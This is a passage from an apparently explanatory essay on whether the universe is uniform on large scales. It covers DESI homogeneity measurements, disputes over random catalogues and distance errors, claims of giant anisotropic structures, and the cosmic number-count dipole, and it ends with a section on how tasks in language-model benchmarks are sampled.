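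The emission-line galaxies have clearly different values in the north and south. The simulated surveys show the same difference, although the simulated universe is statistically the same in both directions, so the difference needn't mean that the real universe varies between them. Most of it arises because DESI's fibres can't all reach galaxies that are very close together on the sky, so the survey misses some close pairs, and because DESI covered the southern sky more patchily. When the researchers removed fibre assignment from the simulations, the gap shrank from 9.6 to 0.5 *h*⁻¹ Mpc.

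### Why some galaxies look more clustered than others

The emission-line galaxies and the quasars come from similar periods of cosmic history, but in the north the homogeneity scale is about 94 *h*⁻¹ Mpc for the galaxies and about 141 *h*⁻¹ Mpc for the quasars. The universe can't have had two degrees of uniformity at the same time, so the difference comes from which objects the astronomers counted.

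Quasars and luminous red galaxies form mainly where matter is densest, so they exaggerate the contrast between dense and sparse regions. Similarly, a population map that showed only skyscrapers would make people look far more concentrated than they are. Cosmologists call this exaggeration galaxy bias. On large scales, a sample with bias *b* has a correlation function ξ that is *b*² times that of matter. In the worked example, doubling the bias would make ξ four times as large and move the crossing from 80 to about 173 *h*⁻¹ Mpc.

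The last column of the table gives the homogeneity scale of matter, which Howlett and colleagues calculated by estimating the bias of each sample and removing its effect. The scale falls steadily from 68 *h*⁻¹ Mpc in the nearest sample to 40 in the most distant. We should expect it to fall with distance, because gravity had had less time to clump matter when light left the distant samples. Removing the bias also makes the northern and southern values agree much better, although this is partly because the fitted bias absorbs the effect of the fibres.

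Removing the bias requires a model of how galaxies trace matter, and the researchers took the shape of matter's clustering from the standard model. The scales for matter are therefore measured less directly than the scales for galaxies. They show that the standard model can describe all six samples consistently, which would be difficult if the galaxies were distributed very differently from what the model predicts.

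### How large a survey has to be

A survey as wide as the homogeneity scale is still too small to be a fair sample. *D*₂ describes how the average count grows, and individual regions can differ from that average by much more than 1 percent.

Hogg and colleagues measured this variation directly by dividing their survey into ten regions, each with the volume of a cube about 280 *h*⁻¹ Mpc on a side, which is four times the homogeneity scale they had found. The density of galaxies varied between regions by 7.3 percent. Subtracting the noise expected from counting a limited number of galaxies lowered this only to 7.0 percent. The standard model predicted about 6.5 percent for galaxies of this type, so the variation was consistent with the cosmological principle. But an astronomer with data from just one of these regions would typically have misjudged the average density by about 7 percent. Averaging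 ten independent regions reduces the error to about 7/√10, or 2.2 percent.

DESI's results show how much cosmic variance matters. The northern quasar sample and the northern sample of red galaxies at redshifts 0.6 to 0.8 each contain about 550,000 objects, but the uncertainty in the homogeneity scale is about 1.7 *h*⁻¹ Mpc for the quasars and 5.7 *h*⁻¹ Mpc for the red galaxies. The quasars are spread through a far larger volume, so they sample more independent regions.

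The problem gets worse at larger scales. The survey that Ntelis and colleagues used covered about 5.1 billion cubic *h*⁻¹ Mpc. By volume alone, that is enough for some 3,500 separate spheres with a radius of 70 *h*⁻¹ Mpc, about 45 with a radius of 300, and only one with a radius of 1,000. The researchers could centre a sphere of any of these sizes on each galaxy, but the large spheres would overlap almost completely and count mostly the same galaxies. Evidence for uniformity is therefore strongest at scales well above the homogeneity scale but well below the size of the survey. A bigger survey extends that range, but even a complete map of the observable universe would contain few separate regions at scales close to its own size.

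Astronomers usually estimate cosmic variance by measuring how much the result varies across mock catalogues, which are simulated surveys. Howlett and colleagues used 1,000 simulations of each sample. The resulting error bars show how much scatter to expect if the standard model is true. As Scrimgeour and colleagues note, nobody could calculate equivalent error bars for a fractal universe, because it has no mean density for regions to vary around.

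Variation on large scales also means that structures can be longer than the homogeneity scale, so reports of structures several times longer do not automatically contradict it.

### Using angles instead of distances

All these measurements require distances, which astronomers calculate from redshifts using models that usually assume the universe is homogeneous. Shao, Gonçalves and colleagues (2025) point out in *Cosmic homogeneity* that the three-dimensional test therefore checks whether this assumption is consistent with the data.

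An angular version of the test avoids the conversion. Astronomers take a thin slice of redshift, in which all the galaxies are at nearly the same distance, and count neighbours within circles on the sky instead of spheres in space. If the galaxies are evenly scattered, the count grows roughly as the square of the angle, so *D*₂ approaches 2 and the 1 percent threshold is 1.98.

Lopes-Dias, Bengaly and colleagues (2026), in *Measurements of the Angular Homogeneity Scale from DESI DR1*, divided 2.1 million luminous red galaxies into 70 slices and found an angular homogeneity scale in every slice, in agreement with simulations. The northern and southern skies gave similar results. Franco, Avila and colleagues (2026), in *Homogeneity scale in the local Universe*, studied 27,289 nearby blue galaxies, chosen because they have a bias of about 1 and so trace matter closely. Two methods gave homogeneity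 scales of 8.9 and 7.9 degrees, and the standard model predicts about 8.1.

The angular test is much less precise. Shao and colleagues obtained 9.2 ± 2.5 degrees for one slice of an earlier survey, and one of Franco and colleagues' two methods has an upper error of 5.5 degrees. A universe noticeably clumpier than the standard model predicts could pass a test with errors that large. Each slice also covers only a thin shell around us, so the test can't show that the density is the same from one shell to the next.

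## When correcting for selection can hide what is being tested

Every survey misses more galaxies in some places than in others, so astronomers have to correct for the losses before they compare the density of galaxies in different shells. But if they estimate the losses from the same data, the correction can erase a real difference in density along with the false ones.

### What a survey misses

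Because telescopes lose faint galaxies with distance, even a perfectly uniform universe would seem to thin out in every direction from Earth.

Coverage of the sky is uneven too. The map from DESI's first data release is patchy because it comes from early in an eight-year programme, before the telescope had covered every area equally well. Astronomers also leave out areas where bright stars or thick dust in the Milky Way spoil the view, and DESI's fibres miss one galaxy in some close pairs.

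DESI's researchers correct for some of these losses by giving galaxies weights, so that a galaxy next to a missed one can count as more than one. They correct for most of the rest with the random catalogue, which has the same gaps as the survey and thins out with distance in the same way.

### Redshifts drawn from the data

Astronomers can fairly easily give the random points realistic positions on the sky, because they know where the telescope pointed. Distances are harder, because to work out independently how many galaxies the survey should have recorded at each redshift, astronomers would need to know how many galaxies of each brightness exist, how galaxies change over time and how often the instrument fails to get a redshift.

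They usually take a shortcut and give each random point the redshift of a real galaxy picked at random from the survey. The random catalogue then thins out with distance in the same way as the data. Howlett and colleagues call these points "reshuffled" and note that analyses of the Sloan survey and WiggleZ used them before DESI did.

Suppose a survey records 1,000 galaxies in a nearby shell and 600 in a more distant shell of the same volume. The telescope may have missed 40 percent of the distant galaxies, or the distant shell may contain 40 percent fewer. If the random catalogue's redshifts are redrawn from the survey's own, it has 600 points in the far shell for every 1,000 in the near one, so the scaled density is the same in both. That is correct if the telescope missed the galaxies, but if they were never there, the correction has hidden a large departure from uniformity.

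### The charge of circularity

Sylos Labini and Antal (2025), in *Large-Scale Galaxy Correlations from the DESI First Data Release*, argue that scaling counts by a uniform catalogue assumes uniformity on large scales, and that the method therefore "effectively builds in the conclusion it seeks to demonstrate". They direct this criticism at WiggleZ and the later studies that copied its correction. They make a similar objection to the two-point correlation function, which presupposes a mean density.

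Some of the DESI researchers accept part of this. In *The Velocity Coherence Scale*, Giani, Howlett and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that the random catalogues might bias the result towards homogeneity. They conclude that scaled counts and the correlation dimension can't test the cosmological principle by themselves, because both presuppose a well-defined mean density. They make an exception for fractals, whose correlation dimension stays below 3.

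### Counting without a random catalogue

Sylos Labini and Antal tried to avoid the correction by choosing galaxies that shouldn't need it. They measured the conditional density, which is the average number of galaxies per unit volume in a sphere centred on a galaxy. They did not divide it by anything from a random catalogue.

They used volume-limited samples, which include only galaxies luminous enough for the survey to record anywhere in the chosen volume, to deal with the loss of faint galaxies. They built four from DESI's bright nearby galaxies. The minimum luminosity in the deepest was about 16 times that in the shallowest. They also used luminous red galaxies at redshifts 0.4 to 0.8, which they considered approximately volume-limited already. They counted only in spheres wholly inside the survey to deal with its edges. Their largest region was a strip of sky 98 degrees long and 10 degrees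 wide.

In a uniform universe, the conditional density should level off as the spheres grow. Sylos Labini and Antal found that it kept falling, roughly as *r*^−0.8. At that rate, each doubling of the radius lowers the density by 43 percent, as in a fractal of dimension 2.2. They reported no transition to uniformity up to about 400 *h*⁻¹ Mpc, around three times the scale at which Howlett and colleagues found one for red galaxies.

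They doubted the results for the largest spheres, because a sphere nearly as wide as the strip fits in only a few places, so the spheres overlap heavily. The decline also became shallower near the limit of each sample, which they attributed to the sample's limited size. They were unsure whether the *r*^−0.8 law continued beyond 200 *h*⁻¹ Mpc and could not exclude a slow transition to uniformity. Given these doubts, their conclusion that no transition occurs up to 400 *h*⁻¹ Mpc is too strong.

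In 2005, Hogg and colleagues also avoided most corrections for missing regions, but they found uniform growth beyond about 70 *h*⁻¹ Mpc. Sylos Labini and Antal reply that the older survey was too small, which probably made the counts level off too early. Their reply depends on the much larger spheres they could use with DESI data.

### Can anyone show that a sample is complete?

Howlett and colleagues answer that nobody can show that a real sample is volume-limited, because nobody can tell from counts alone whether the survey missed galaxies or the galaxies were never there. A luminosity cut removes one reason for missing galaxies, but the survey can still miss them because of fibres, dust or failed redshift measurements.

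Redrawing the redshifts can therefore make an uneven universe look uniform, but an analyst who doesn't redraw them may mistake missing galaxies for empty space and see unevenness that isn't there. Howlett and colleagues say that neither choice is obviously superior.

Sylos Labini and Antal have some evidence that their samples are sound. They got reasonably stable results when they changed the redshift limits of the red-galaxy sample. They also applied their method to DESI's random catalogues, which include the survey's known losses but no clustering, and found the flat density they expected. The known losses are therefore unlikely to explain the decline, but losses that the catalogues don't reproduce still could. Howlett and colleagues suspect that such losses do explain it, but they did not rerun the method to check.

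### Four artificial universes

To find out whether their own method could recognise an uneven universe, Howlett and colleagues built four artificial ones. Each was a box 2,000 *h*⁻¹ Mpc on a side with a million points in it:

- In the uniform universe, they scattered the points evenly at random.
- In the Gaussian universe, the points were densest at the centre and thinned out equally in every direction.
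- In the giant void, the centre was nearly empty and the density rose outwards.
- In the "Swiss cheese" universe, they cut empty spherical holes of many sizes out of an even scatter, which made it a fractal.

They analysed each universe as seen by an observer at the centre and by another some 350 *h*⁻¹ Mpc away. For each observer, they used one random catalogue that filled the box evenly and one with redshifts redrawn from the data. The table shows how each universe appeared:

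| Universe | Centre, even catalogue | Centre, redrawn redshifts | Off centre, redrawn redshifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Uniform | Uniform | Uniform |
| Gaussian | Uneven | **Uniform** | Uneven |
| Giant void | Uneven | **Uniform** | Uneven |
| Swiss cheese | Uneven | Uneven | Uneven |

Both wrong answers, in bold, come from placing the observer at the centre and redrawing the redshifts. From the centre, the density depends only on distance, and the redrawn redshifts copy any pattern in distance. An observer elsewhere sees more galaxies on one side of the sky, and dividing by the random points doesn't remove that difference because they are spread evenly across the sky. The holes in the Swiss cheese are scattered in all directions, so the redrawn redshifts can't copy them from any position.

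These results refute the claim that a random catalogue always produces uniformity. They also confirm that DESI's measurements are good evidence against a fractal universe. But Howlett and colleagues say they cannot rule out a universe that is isotropic around us but inhomogeneous. They consider it unlikely that we live at the centre of such a universe, so the argument against it still relies on the Copernican principle.

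Howlett and colleagues describe the positions from which their method wrongly finds the universe uniform as "rather finely-tuned", but they tried only two. The off-centre observer was far from the centre, given the Gaussian universe's standard deviation of 400 *h*⁻¹ Mpc, so we can't tell how close an observer has to be for the method to make this mistake. The artificial universes are also extremely uneven, and a gentler change in density would be harder to detect.

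With the even catalogue, the researchers reached the right verdict in every case, but only because they looked beyond the 1 percent threshold. For the central observer, the Gaussian universe and the giant void both came within 1 percent of uniformity, then deviated from it again in larger spheres. An analyst who stopped at the first crossing would have reported a homogeneity scale for a universe that doesn't have one.

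### A difference that came from the fibres

In the simulated DESI surveys, the method made the opposite error and found unevenness that wasn't there. The false difference of about 10 *h*⁻¹ Mpc between the northern and southern emission-line galaxies nearly vanished when the researchers removed fibre assignment from the simulations.

Losing very close pairs of galaxies can change a measurement at 100 *h*⁻¹ Mpc because a sphere includes everything inside it. If a galaxy loses a close neighbour, the count is one too low in the smallest sphere around it and in every larger one. The missing pair matters less as the total grows, but the 1 percent threshold is strict enough for small errors to shift the scale at which the counts cross it. DESI's weights can't fully compensate, because they are designed to correct the correlation function at large separations, while the counts in spheres also include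 pairs at small separations.

Howlett and colleagues cite this as a reason to distrust volume-limited samples from the current data. It is also a warning about their own method, since the false difference appeared even with a random catalogue and weights. They dealt with it by comparing each half of the sky with simulations of that half, which contain the same fault. The comparison is fair, but it tests whether the data match the standard model, a narrower question than whether the universe is uniform.

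### Are the distances right?

A more basic problem may affect the *r*^−0.8 result. In *The local galaxy distribution does not violate the cosmological principle*, Sawala (2026) found that the map in a later *Nature* paper that Sylos Labini co-wrote was too large, and traced the error to coordinates from Sylos Labini and Antal's study.

The error seems to come from confusing two kinds of distance. Maps of galaxies use comoving distance, which factors out the expansion of the universe. Luminosity distance, which we infer from how dim an object looks, is larger by a factor of 1 + *z*, where *z* is the redshift, because expansion also dims the light. According to Sawala, the coordinates give luminosity distances in Mpc as if they were comoving distances in *h*⁻¹ Mpc, which makes every distance too large by a factor of (1 + *z*)/*h*. Sawala showed this for bright nearby galaxies and said only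 that the error possibly affected the red galaxies too.

For the red galaxies, Sylos Labini and Antal put redshift 0.4 at about 2,100 *h*⁻¹ Mpc. In the cosmological model they used, the comoving distance to that redshift is about 1,090 *h*⁻¹ Mpc, while the luminosity distance is about 2,170 Mpc, close to their number.

The size of their spheres provides a second check. The largest sphere that fits in the strip touches both long edges, which are 10 degrees apart, and the far boundary at redshift 0.8. If that boundary is at distance *D*, the radius of the sphere is

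*D* × sin 5° / (1 + sin 5°) = 0.080 *D*

The true comoving distance to the boundary is about 1,950 *h*⁻¹ Mpc, which allows spheres with a radius of at most 156 *h*⁻¹ Mpc. The mistaken distance of about 5,020 *h*⁻¹ Mpc would allow a radius of 402 *h*⁻¹ Mpc, which matches the reported limit of about 400. Spheres that large would not fit inside the strip at the correct distances, so the error almost certainly affects the red galaxies as well.

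For these galaxies, the mistaken distances are between 2 and 2.6 times too large. Sylos Labini and Antal were more confident in their results up to 200 *h*⁻¹ Mpc, which corresponds to a true distance of about 80 to 100. Howlett and colleagues put the homogeneity scale of DESI's red galaxies at 132 to 142 *h*⁻¹ Mpc. The more reliable part of the measurement thus ends before the transition they found, and even the largest spheres extend only slightly past it. The corrected distances don't support the claim that there is no transition up to 400 *h*⁻¹ Mpc, and they remove most of the sample's advantage in size over the survey that Hogg and colleagues used.

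The exponent is harder to judge. If every distance were too large by the same factor, the density would still fall as *r*^−0.8, but over a shorter range. Strongly clustered galaxies can also show such a decline in a universe that becomes uniform. If we double the galaxy bias in the previous section's worked example, the density falls about as *r*^−0.8 at 20 *h*⁻¹ Mpc, but only as *r*^−0.35 at 40. Sylos Labini and Antal found the steeper decline up to roughly 100 in their units, which is 40 to 50 in correct units for the red galaxies, so a simple change of scale may not explain all of it. The error also grows with distance, which makes the far part of a sample look too sparse and could change the slope. Only a new analysis with the right distances would settle how much of the decline is real.

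### Trying a test on cases built to fail it

Before trusting a pass, we should try the test on cases that ought to fail. If DESI's researchers had tried their method only on uniform universes, every one would have passed, and they would not have learned that a universe with the observer at the centre of a giant void also passes. The cases should include the failure that the correction seems most likely to hide. For redrawn redshifts, that failure is a density that changes only with distance.

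A test also needs cases that should pass and that include all the faults of the real measurement. The simulations without fibres would not have revealed the false difference between north and south.

Sylos Labini and Antal tested their method on a random catalogue, which should pass. But random points have no clustering, so there was no homogeneity scale to measure incorrectly. If they had applied the same conversion from redshift to distance to a simulated survey with realistic clustering and a known homogeneity scale, they would have measured a scale about twice the true one, an error that would have been hard to miss.

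## Checking claims that the universe is not uniform

Every few years, astronomers report something that looks too large or too lopsided for a uniform universe. To judge such a report, we need to know what the same telescope and analysis would find in a universe that obeys the cosmological principle. Such a universe is still clumpy, so it can produce some striking patterns.

### Giant structures

In June 2021, the astrophysicist Alexia Lopez presented the Giant Arc, a curve of distant galaxies about 3.3 billion light years (1,000 Mpc) long. It would take 20 full moons to hide it, according to Quanta Magazine's *Cosmologists Parry Attacks on the Vaunted Cosmological Principle*. The arc is over four times as long as the homogeneity scale of 210 to 240 Mpc that Lopes-Dias and colleagues found for galaxies at a similar distance. In 2024, Lopez announced the Big Ring, which is about 1.3 billion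 light years across and in the same part of the sky.

How surprising this is depends on how often a uniform universe would produce something similar. That is easy to underestimate if we notice a pattern first and calculate its probability afterwards. Suppose an arc this striking has a 1 in 1,000 chance of appearing at any particular spot. A large survey contains many spots, and astronomers would have been just as struck by a ring, a wall or a straight line. If there were 2,000 independent opportunities for a striking pattern, the chance of at least one would be

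1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰ = 0.86, or 86 percent.

The more patterns researchers look for in a map of the sky, the more likely they are to find one that seems remarkable by chance. Statisticians call this the look-elsewhere effect. It is hard to correct for because nobody can list all the patterns that would have seemed remarkable. Researchers can avoid the problem by describing a pattern before looking for it in a new part of the sky, or by having a program search real and simulated maps by the same rules.

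In 2013, astronomers reported a group of quasars stretching across 4 billion light years and wrote that it "challenges the assumption of the cosmological principle". The cosmologist Seshadri Nadathur checked this claim by scattering points completely at random in simulated universes and running a cluster-finding program on them. The program found groups as large as the quasar group. Such programs typically join any two points closer than a chosen distance, then join their neighbours, and so on. If the chosen distance is long enough, chains of unrelated points can stretch across much of the map.

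Random points were a sufficient comparison here because they reproduced the pattern. A structure larger than any in a random scatter might show only that galaxies cluster, which is already known, so this comparison can't establish a discovery. To challenge the cosmological principle, a structure has to be larger than we would expect in mock catalogues, which contain realistic clustering and the survey's gaps. A fair test compares the largest structure in the real map with the largest in each mock. If 150 of 1,000 mocks contain one at least as long, the real one is unremarkable.

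In 2025, Sawala and several colleagues made this kind of comparison for the Giant Arc by applying the discoverers' method to a very large simulation of a standard-model universe. They found that similar patterns were common. Sawala also cites several earlier structures that turned out to be chance patterns or to fit the standard model, and lists sparse sampling as one cause of false alarms. Lopez's data are sparse because they reveal a galaxy only if its gas absorbs light from a quasar behind it. The Big Ring was found in the same kind of data, so it is open to the same objection.

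Nadathur told Quanta Magazine that finding matter still lumpy at larger and larger scales would be more convincing than finding a single enormous structure. Under the standard model, such structures are rare but possible at any size.

### A claim about the orientation of galaxies

In a June 2026 *Nature* paper, *Detection of anisotropic cosmic structures on a gigaparsec scale*, Sylos Labini and Marco Galoppo reported evidence of persistent lumpiness. (A gigaparsec is 1,000 Mpc.) They used a large part of DESI's first data release instead of picking out one odd-looking structure, so the look-elsewhere effect was not an obvious problem.

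The method records the distance between every pair of galaxies in a slice of the map and the orientation of the line that joins them. If we sort the orientations into 18 bins of 10 degrees, each bin should hold about 5.6 percent of the pairs at any given distance if the map is isotropic. The more the bins differ, the more anisotropic the map is at that distance.

Some difference between directions is inevitable, because one long wall of galaxies makes lines along the wall more common. Sylos Labini and his colleagues claimed that the real map has much more anisotropy than simulations of the standard model, so their claim depends on both the map and the simulations being right. He stressed in a WIRED interview, which Fast Feed reposted, that they were not claiming the whole universe has a single preferred direction.

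Other cosmologists doubted the claim before anyone had found an error. In Scientific American's *Did two physicists just upend decades of cosmology research?*, David Spergel said the claim would imply fluctuations in the cosmic microwave background (CMB) roughly a hundred times larger than those observed. John Peacock said it seemed to conflict with other results from the same DESI data.

### A stretched map and the wrong mocks

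Within about a week, Sawala had reanalysed the data and found the distance error described in the previous section. The error stretches the map by a factor of (1 + *z*)/*h*.

The main sample has 36,290 galaxies in a thin cylinder, supposedly 600 *h*⁻¹ Mpc across. Sawala calculates that this region is stretched by a factor of about 1.50 on the near side, rising to 1.68 on the far side, and that its true width is only about 350 *h*⁻¹ Mpc. The map also contains the Sloan Great Wall, a huge, well-known concentration of galaxies about 235 *h*⁻¹ Mpc away. The published coordinates enlarge it and place it about 59 percent too far from Earth. When Sawala deliberately made the suspected mistake with DESI's data, the result closely matched the published map.

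Enlarging a map makes the universe look too clumpy, because clustering weakens as the separation between galaxies grows. If we stretch a map by a factor of 1.6, galaxies that are really 50 *h*⁻¹ Mpc apart appear to be 80 *h*⁻¹ Mpc apart. With the power law used earlier to illustrate the homogeneity scale, the correlation function is 1.6^1.8 = 2.3 times as large at 50 as at 80, so we would find more than twice the clustering we expected. The stretching also increases with distance from us, so it lengthens structures more along the line of sight than across it and makes the universe falsely appear to have a preferred direction.

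The simulations had a separate fault. In a comment on telescoper's blog post about the dispute, *Structures on Gigaparsec Scales?*, Nadathur noted that they seemed to contain the positions of dark matter particles instead of galaxies. Such simulations leave out galaxy bias, so their points are less clustered than real galaxies.

Particle mocks also leave out redshift-space distortions, which are errors in galaxies' apparent positions caused by their own motions. Galaxies on the near side of a dense wall fall towards it and away from us, which raises their redshifts and makes them seem farther away. Galaxies on the far side fall towards us and seem nearer. Both groups therefore appear closer to the wall than they are, which makes the wall stand out more.

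Sawala built better mocks from FLAMINGO, a simulation that includes galaxy formation. He selected the brightest simulated galaxies, as many as in the real sample, and shifted their positions according to their velocities. He measured orientations with Sylos Labini and Galoppo's code. The simulated anisotropy matched DESI's only when he used correct distances and mocks that included both galaxy bias and redshift-space distortions. Even with correct distances, the particle mocks would have made the real universe look too anisotropic.

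All of Sawala's mocks come from one simulated box about 680 *h*⁻¹ Mpc wide, which he cut into 17 adjacent slabs. Neighbouring slabs share large structures, so the mocks aren't independent, and a small excess at the largest scales could go unnoticed. But the excess in the *Nature* paper was very large, and the distance error and the unsuitable mocks are enough to explain it.

Sylos Labini responded, according to Scientific American's *Physicist says splashy new cosmology study made ‘elemental’ mistake*, that Sawala had analysed the patchiness of the structures and not their orientation. Sawala answered that the mistakes matter either way. Sylos Labini's response is also unconvincing because Sawala's paper does include the orientation test. No correction, retraction or formal reply seems to have followed by early December 2026.

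CREF, Sylos Labini's institute, had said in *Anisotropic structures identified on a cosmic scale* (2026) that checks with random catalogues and simulations were evidence against systematic errors. But such checks miss a distance error if the simulated points don't go through the same conversion as the real data. Comparing the Sloan Great Wall's distance in the data with its known distance could have revealed the error.

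### Measuring our motion by counting

A third kind of claim has held up much better. The CMB is about 0.12 percent warmer than average in one direction and cooler by the same amount in the opposite direction, a pattern called a dipole. Almost all cosmologists attribute it to our motion, because light from ahead of a moving observer is shifted to higher frequencies. The required speed is about 370 kilometres per second, or 0.00123 times the speed of light.

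George Ellis and John Baldwin proposed a way to check this in 1984. If we are moving at that speed, we should also count slightly more distant galaxies ahead of us than behind us. *Cracking into RACS* (2026) gives the expected size of the effect as

*D* = [2 + *x*(1 + *α*)] *v*/*c*

*D* is the fractional excess of sources straight ahead, *v* is our speed and *c* is the speed of light.

The 2 comes from aberration, which makes sources appear shifted towards our direction of travel, much as rain seems to come from ahead when we run. This raises the number of sources in a patch of sky straight ahead by a fraction 2*v*/*c*.

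The rest comes from brightness. Sources ahead of us look brighter by a fraction (1 + *α*)*v*/*c*, where *α* describes how quickly a source's brightness falls with frequency. A survey includes only sources above some brightness limit, so the brightening adds a few more to the count. How quickly the count grows as the limit gets fainter is described by *x*. If *x* is 1, making every source 1 percent brighter adds 1 percent to the count.

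For typical radio galaxies, with *x* = 1 and *α* = 0.75, the formula gives

*D* = [2 + 1 × 1.75] × 0.00123 = 0.0046

A patch that would hold 10,000 sources on average should therefore hold about 46 more if it lies straight ahead and 46 fewer if it lies straight behind. Chance changes a count of 10,000 by about 100, so astronomers have to combine counts from most of the sky. With *N* sources, the chance error in each component of the dipole is at least √(3/*N*). That is 0.017 for 10,000 sources, nearly four times the expected signal, and 0.0017 for a million. *The kinematic cosmic dipole beyond Ellis and Baldwin* (2026) notes that catalogues in 1984 were too small for the test.

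### A dipole that is too large

In 2021, Nathan Secrest and colleagues applied the test to 1.36 million quasars observed by WISE, an infrared satellite. The values of *x* and *α* are higher for these quasars, so the expected dipole was about 0.007, but they measured 0.0155. *Testing the cosmological principle with quasars* (2026) reports that the dipole pointed about 27 degrees away from the CMB dipole, and that the result rejected motion alone as the explanation at 4.9 sigma. If motion alone were the cause, a discrepancy that large would occur by chance about once in two million tries.

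Radio surveys also show an excess. Lukas Böhme and colleagues combined three of them in 2025 and found a dipole 3.67 ± 0.49 times the expected size, a discrepancy of 5.4 sigma. A single radio galaxy can appear in a catalogue as several separate blobs, so the entries aren't all independent, and the counts vary more than the usual error bars allow. The excess remained after the team accounted for this extra variation.

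If we were moving faster than the CMB suggests, our speed would be about 800 kilometres per second based on the quasars and 1,360 based on the combined radio surveys. Both speeds can't be right unless the quasars and radio galaxies are moving relative to each other. The disagreement may be smaller than this, since *Wising up to CatWISE* (2026) finds the quasar result remarkably consistent with that of one older radio survey. Another possibility is that the universe really contains slightly more sources on one side of the sky, which would conflict with the cosmological principle.

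### Could the surveys be wrong?

If *x* is 1, a radio survey that measured sources as 1.2 percent too bright on one side of the sky and 1.2 percent too faint on the other would create a false dipole of 0.012, enough to account for the whole radio excess.

One known fault in the quasar catalogue is that the number of quasars changes with angle from the plane of Earth's orbit. *Wising up to CatWISE* models this fault with simulations and still finds an excess. An infrared satellite and radio telescopes on the ground are unlikely to share many faults, so a single instrumental error can't easily explain both results, though separate errors could.

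The rough agreement in direction with the CMB dipole is weaker evidence against survey errors than it seems, because our real motion pulls the measured dipole towards the CMB direction. If we subtract the contribution expected from our motion, the remaining excess in the quasar result points about 47 degrees away from the CMB dipole. A random direction would be at least that close about one time in six.

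The formula could be wrong instead. Takeuchi (2026), in *A General Formulation of the Kinematic Dipole as a Functional of Selection*, points out that it assumes simple power laws for brightness and counts, while real surveys contain sources with varied spectra and have detection limits that change across the sky. Correcting for these differences matters in precise work, but the corrections would have to be very large to remove the anomaly. A wrong value of *x* could explain the radio excess by itself only if the true value were 6.7 instead of 1, and astronomers can check *x* by counting sources near the survey's limit.

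Nearby clumps of galaxies might also add to the counts on one side of the sky. *Modified Gravity and the Origin of the Excess Radio Galaxy Number-Count Dipole* (2026) argues that local or medium-sized structures can't produce a radio dipole three to four times the expected size. The argument is less decisive for the smaller quasar excess.

### The results of 2026

In August 2026, Lee, Oh and colleagues selected a new sample from the WISE data with improved criteria and still found a dipole about 2.5 times the expected size, at 5.3 sigma (*Dipole Anisotropy in Newly Sampled AGN Population*). This makes it less likely that the excess came from the way Secrest and colleagues chose their quasars. But both samples come from the same satellite's data, so a fault in the observations could still explain the excess.

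The evidence from DESI is mixed. *Testing the cosmological principle with quasars* finds that the quasar dipole in the first data release is consistent with the CMB. *Measuring peculiar velocity and tomographic redshift dipole with DESI DR1 catalogs* (2026) gets an implausibly large dipole from quasar counts in the same release, and attributes it to limited sky coverage and uneven completeness. When a survey covers only part of the sky, other kinds of unevenness can look like a dipole, so DESI's counts can't yet confirm or refute the excess.

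The second of these papers also measures our motion from the quasars' redshifts. Quasars ahead of us should have slightly lower redshifts, by about 0.003 for a quasar at redshift 1.5. This method is less sensitive to missing objects, because losing some quasars on one side lowers the count there but may not change their average redshift. The result agrees with the CMB. *Tensions in Cosmology* (2026) reports that an earlier analysis of quasars and galaxies from eBOSS, a Sloan survey, also agreed with the CMB, though data from BOSS, the survey before eBOSS, had errors that the analysis couldn't model.

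These redshift results suggest that we are moving at about the speed the CMB implies, so faster motion is probably not the reason for the extra sources. But we can't tell from the redshifts whether the extra sources are real. If one side of the sky had 1 percent more quasars, with the same mix of redshifts, the average redshift would be the same in both directions.

*Modified Gravity and the Origin of the Excess Radio Galaxy Number-Count Dipole* describes another test by Johnson and colleagues, who used CMB light scattered by moving gas to reconstruct how the CMB dipole would look from distant places. Their results exclude many explanations for the excess dipole that are based on new physics, including unevenness on scales larger than the observable universe. The test doesn't use source counts, so it can't show whether the counts contain errors.

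The dipole anomaly is unresolved. Several surveys show it at around 5 sigma, and nobody has identified errors that would explain it, but the redshifts don't support the idea that we are moving faster than the CMB implies. The cosmologist Ruth Durrer and colleagues have proposed measuring our speed by combining several ways our motion changes how distant galaxies appear. They calculate that observatories now being built or starting work could distinguish speeds that differ by a few percent.

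## How designers choose what an evaluation set contains

A galaxy survey's selection function depends mostly on brightness, distance and where the telescope pointed. An evaluation set has a selection function too, but it comes from designers' decisions about where to look for tasks, which to keep and how to word them. These decisions are often linked to the outcome the set measures, as when designers keep a question because models get it wrong. Astronomers would have a comparable problem if they kept only the patches of sky that looked uneven, then used them to measure how uneven the universe is.

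### How the designers of 445 benchmarks found their tasks

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. They searched the proceedings of six leading conferences up to 2024 and found 2,189 papers that mentioned both benchmarks and language models. A language model screened out most of the unsuitable papers, which left 522. Then 29 experts read those, kept 445 and answered the same list of questions about each. One question was how the designers had sampled their tasks:

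| Method | What the designers did | Share of benchmarks | Share using only this method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted | Defined a range of tasks and deliberately picked items from it | 55.2% | 17.5% |
| Criterion | Kept items that met stated rules | 46.2% | 10.8% |
| Convenience | Took data that was readily available | 39.3% or 27.0% | 12.3% |
| Random | Defined a range of tasks and drew items at random | 17.1% | 7.0% |

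Bean and colleagues give two inconsistent figures for convenience sampling. In their results, they report that 12.3 percent of benchmarks relied on it entirely and "another 27.0%" in part, which makes 39.3 percent. In their recommendations, they give 27.0 percent as the total. The higher figure fits the paper's other numbers better. Only 47.6 percent of benchmarks used a single method, so if the reviewers recorded a method for every benchmark, the remaining 52.4 percent used at least two each, and the four shares should add up to at least 152 percent. They reach that total only with the higher figure.

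These shares are rough, because two reviewers who independently assessed 46 of the papers often disagreed about sampling. Their agreement was 0.12 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Still, for most benchmarks to use random sampling, it would have to be about three times as common as the reviewers thought. Even the designers who sampled at random drew from a range of tasks they had defined themselves, such as passages from scientific papers, which may not resemble what users ask.

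Fewer than 10 percent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, such as turning a plain-language request into a working database query. About 41 percent used at least some artificial tasks, such as questions about what the characters in a made-up conversation believe. The reviewers agreed only slightly more on realism than on sampling, with an agreement score of 0.15. Only 16 percent of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so readers of the rest couldn't easily tell whether a gap between two models was due to chance.

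The review leaves out benchmarks that companies released without publishing at a conference, and it can't tell us whether practice has improved since 2024.

### Keeping the questions that models get wrong

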